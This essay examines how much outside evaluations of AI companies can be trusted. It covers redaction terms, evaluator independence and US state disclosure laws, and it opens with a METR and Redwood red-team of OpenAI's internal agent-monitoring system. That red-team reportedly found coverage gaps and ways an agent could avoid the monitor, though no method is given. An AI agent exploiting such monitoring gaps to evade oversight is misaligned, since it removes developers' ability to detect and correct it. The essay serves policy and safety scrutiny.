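Outside evaluators avoid some of the pressures on employees because they don't depend on the company for a salary or a visa, but they do depend on it for access.

From 21 July to 11 August 2026, an employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, tested the system that OpenAI uses to watch its internal AI agents for misbehaviour. Rein and Kaufman (2026) describe unusually deep access in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*. They could read OpenAI's code, its internal documentation and its instructions to the monitor, and they interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers. They found gaps in what the system covered and ways an agent could have avoided it.

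OpenAI controlled how much of this the public would learn. Its researchers and security staff received the full 61-page report, the leaders of METR and Redwood received a 38-page version with OpenAI's redactions, and everybody else got a short post. Bot Mutiny's *METR Finds Gaps in OpenAI Agent Monitoring* (2026) explains that METR had agreed beforehand to publish only a brief account, and that OpenAI could remove anything it considered confidential or sensitive "in its sole discretion". METR had no right to describe the removed material without OpenAI's agreement. METR did endorse every finding it published.

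OpenAI responded that METR's findings had helped it strengthen its safeguards. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026) reports that OpenAI told METR it had since fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but that METR had not checked this. OpenAI has preliminarily agreed to let METR assess its monitoring again, which could show whether those flaws are fixed.

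METR stands behind the published findings, so they are strong evidence that the system had real flaws in July, but they don't show how many other flaws there were. OpenAI let an unflattering account appear even though the terms allowed it to remove so much. That counts slightly in its favour, though suppressing the account would have been awkward just after three safety researchers were dismissed.

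OpenAI has accepted better terms at other times. Earlier in the year it joined Anthropic, Google and Meta in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed, but METR said they "had no editorial control". METR investigated the Hugging Face break-in that summer, and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) could state that OpenAI had removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted. There may be a good reason for the difference, because details of a monitoring system could help an agent evade it, but saying that something important is missing would not give an agent that help.

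### Who chooses what the evaluator sees

A company can also invite an outsider to look at something it is proud of. The outsider's praise may be honest and still provide almost no evidence of the company's commitment to safety.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that every company has ten safeguards, of which nine work at a committed company and four work at an uncommitted one. If the company chooses which three to show an evaluator, either kind can pick three that work, so the evaluator's praise has a likelihood ratio of 1. If the evaluator picks three at random, all three will work 70% of the time at the committed company and about 3% of the time at the uncommitted one, which gives the same praise a likelihood ratio of 21.

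An evaluator's praise is also more credible if the evaluator announces the work before starting. An uncommitted company that could secretly arrange 20 such checks and publish only the best would have roughly an even chance of getting a perfect result. Praise would then be only about twice as likely for a committed company as for an uncommitted one, even if every evaluator chose freely and reported honestly.

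Outsiders can also miss problems if they get access too late, and they have often tested a model only just before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that some of the worst risks may arise much earlier, while the company is using the model internally, and that many depend on the company's procedures as well as the model. Apollo therefore wants evaluators to have the same access as employees.

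Sam Altman promised something close to this on 12 September 2026, when he said that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" at OpenAI. On 16 November OpenAI announced a first round with Apollo, METR, the non-profit Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire. Mowshowitz praised the choice of partners and OpenAI's decision to let them in voluntarily, but concluded that the arrangement did not meet Altman's promise.

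Some of the restrictions affect researchers' own words directly. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. After the October dismissals, a worried researcher may well decide not to make contact. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless it can verify the information independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. That rule protects OpenAI from gossip and honest mistakes, but it also gives OpenAI another chance to keep researchers' words from being published. Apollo may at least tell readers when OpenAI has declined to confirm something.

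Tomek Korbak, one of the dismissed researchers, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". OpenAI told NPR that no standards for such evaluations exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, and that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees.

| Evaluation | What the company may remove | Can the evaluator tell readers that something is missing? |
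|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood on OpenAI's monitoring | Anything it judges confidential or sensitive | Only if OpenAI agrees |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Non-public information, and all results on models that OpenAI uses only internally | Yes, if the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Yes, including how the removal affects its conclusions |
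| METR on AI research at Anthropic | Confidential information | Yes, including whether its findings depended significantly on what was removed |

The terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* show how an evaluation can protect secrets without making the company the sole judge of its redactions. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings, and Transluce can take disputes over access or redactions to that committee. Transluce will also publish which requests for access OpenAI refused. But OpenAI approves the individual evaluators, and the terms ban results about internal models, which are the models outsiders know least about.

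Companies also reasonably ask for time to fix a flaw before an evaluator reveals it. OpenAI included this in its September principles for assessors (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). The delay needs a limit, or a company could prevent publication by never finishing the fix. Security researchers often give software companies 90 days.

Money and friendship can weaken an evaluation even when its terms look strict. An evaluator that hopes to be invited back has a reason to be lenient. Transluce is taking no payment for its pilot, though OpenAI is covering the computing costs. Goodfire's independence is easier to question. Mowshowitz relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. He also thinks Goodfire's work at OpenAI looks a lot like ordinary contract work.

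The first dispute had begun by early December, when Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said that OpenAI had interpreted the assessment as covering "one part of one model's training" (EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026). *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. Outsiders can't easily judge who is right, but they know about the disagreement because Apollo had insisted on being free to explain the limits of its work. If Apollo later reports that it found nothing wrong, readers will know to ask how much it was able to examine.

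### What the law requires

A company can withdraw from a voluntary arrangement or never enter one, but state laws in the US now impose a few of these duties on every large developer. The table draws on two 2026 summaries, *New York RAISE Act* by The Paypers and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

| Law | Starts | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
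| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027, with audits from 2028 | Undergo an independent audit every year |

As enacted in 2025, California's SB 53 protects employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents when they report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or people inside the company with the power to act. It doesn't protect public statements, such as a post on X or an interview with a journalist. The law should help officials learn the facts, but whether researchers can also tell the public still depends on their contract with the company.

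Incident reports have a similar limitation. In California they go to the Office of Emergency Services and are exempt from public records requests, so the public will mostly see anonymised summaries. This protects security details and trade secrets, but it also hides which company had the incident. The law takes a better approach to documents that companies must publish. Companies may remove trade secrets and sensitive security information, but they must describe, as far as possible, what kind of material they removed and why. METR had no right to give readers that much information about OpenAI's monitoring.

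Penalties may be too small to change much. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, roughly what Anthropic spent on computing every 13 minutes in the third quarter of 2026. Illinois's audits could reveal more than either state's reports, but the company chooses and pays its auditor, who will want to be rehired the next year and so may be lenient.

Strauss and O'Reilly (2025), in *AI Isn’t a Superintelligence. It's a Market in Need of Disclosure*, propose using securities law. They argue that AI companies should promptly report serious incidents to investors, under definitions in plain English, and that regulators should bring cases against companies that mislead. Officials already know how to enforce such rules. But these rules cover what matters to investors, and a researcher may be most worried about a failure that has not yet cost the company anything.

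Like the duty to publish a safety framework, these laws make it harder to tell which companies are committed to safety. Suppose five of ten companies are committed, and that without a law 60% of the committed companies and 10% of the others would publish their incidents. Only three or four companies would publish, but each of them would be 86% likely to be committed, up from 50%. If a law makes all ten publish, outsiders learn about every company's incidents but can no longer tell which companies would have volunteered.

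British law has already had this effect on a smaller matter. *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (Stan, 2026) reports that Google is letting the union Prospect recruit staff at its UK offices after a new law gave unions a right to enter workplaces. If Google had let the union in before the law changed, the decision would have suggested something about its attitude to organised staff.

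Requiring companies to publish reports is usually worthwhile, even though publishing then no longer shows willingness. Outsiders most need to hear about the companies that would never have volunteered, and the reports themselves may contain better evidence than the willingness to publish them did. If one company stops using a model after a serious failure and another continues after three, that difference bears directly on their commitment to safety.

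Companies can still distinguish themselves by doing more than the law requires. A company that published its California incident reports under its own name, with only the dangerous details removed, would give up a protection that its competitors kept.
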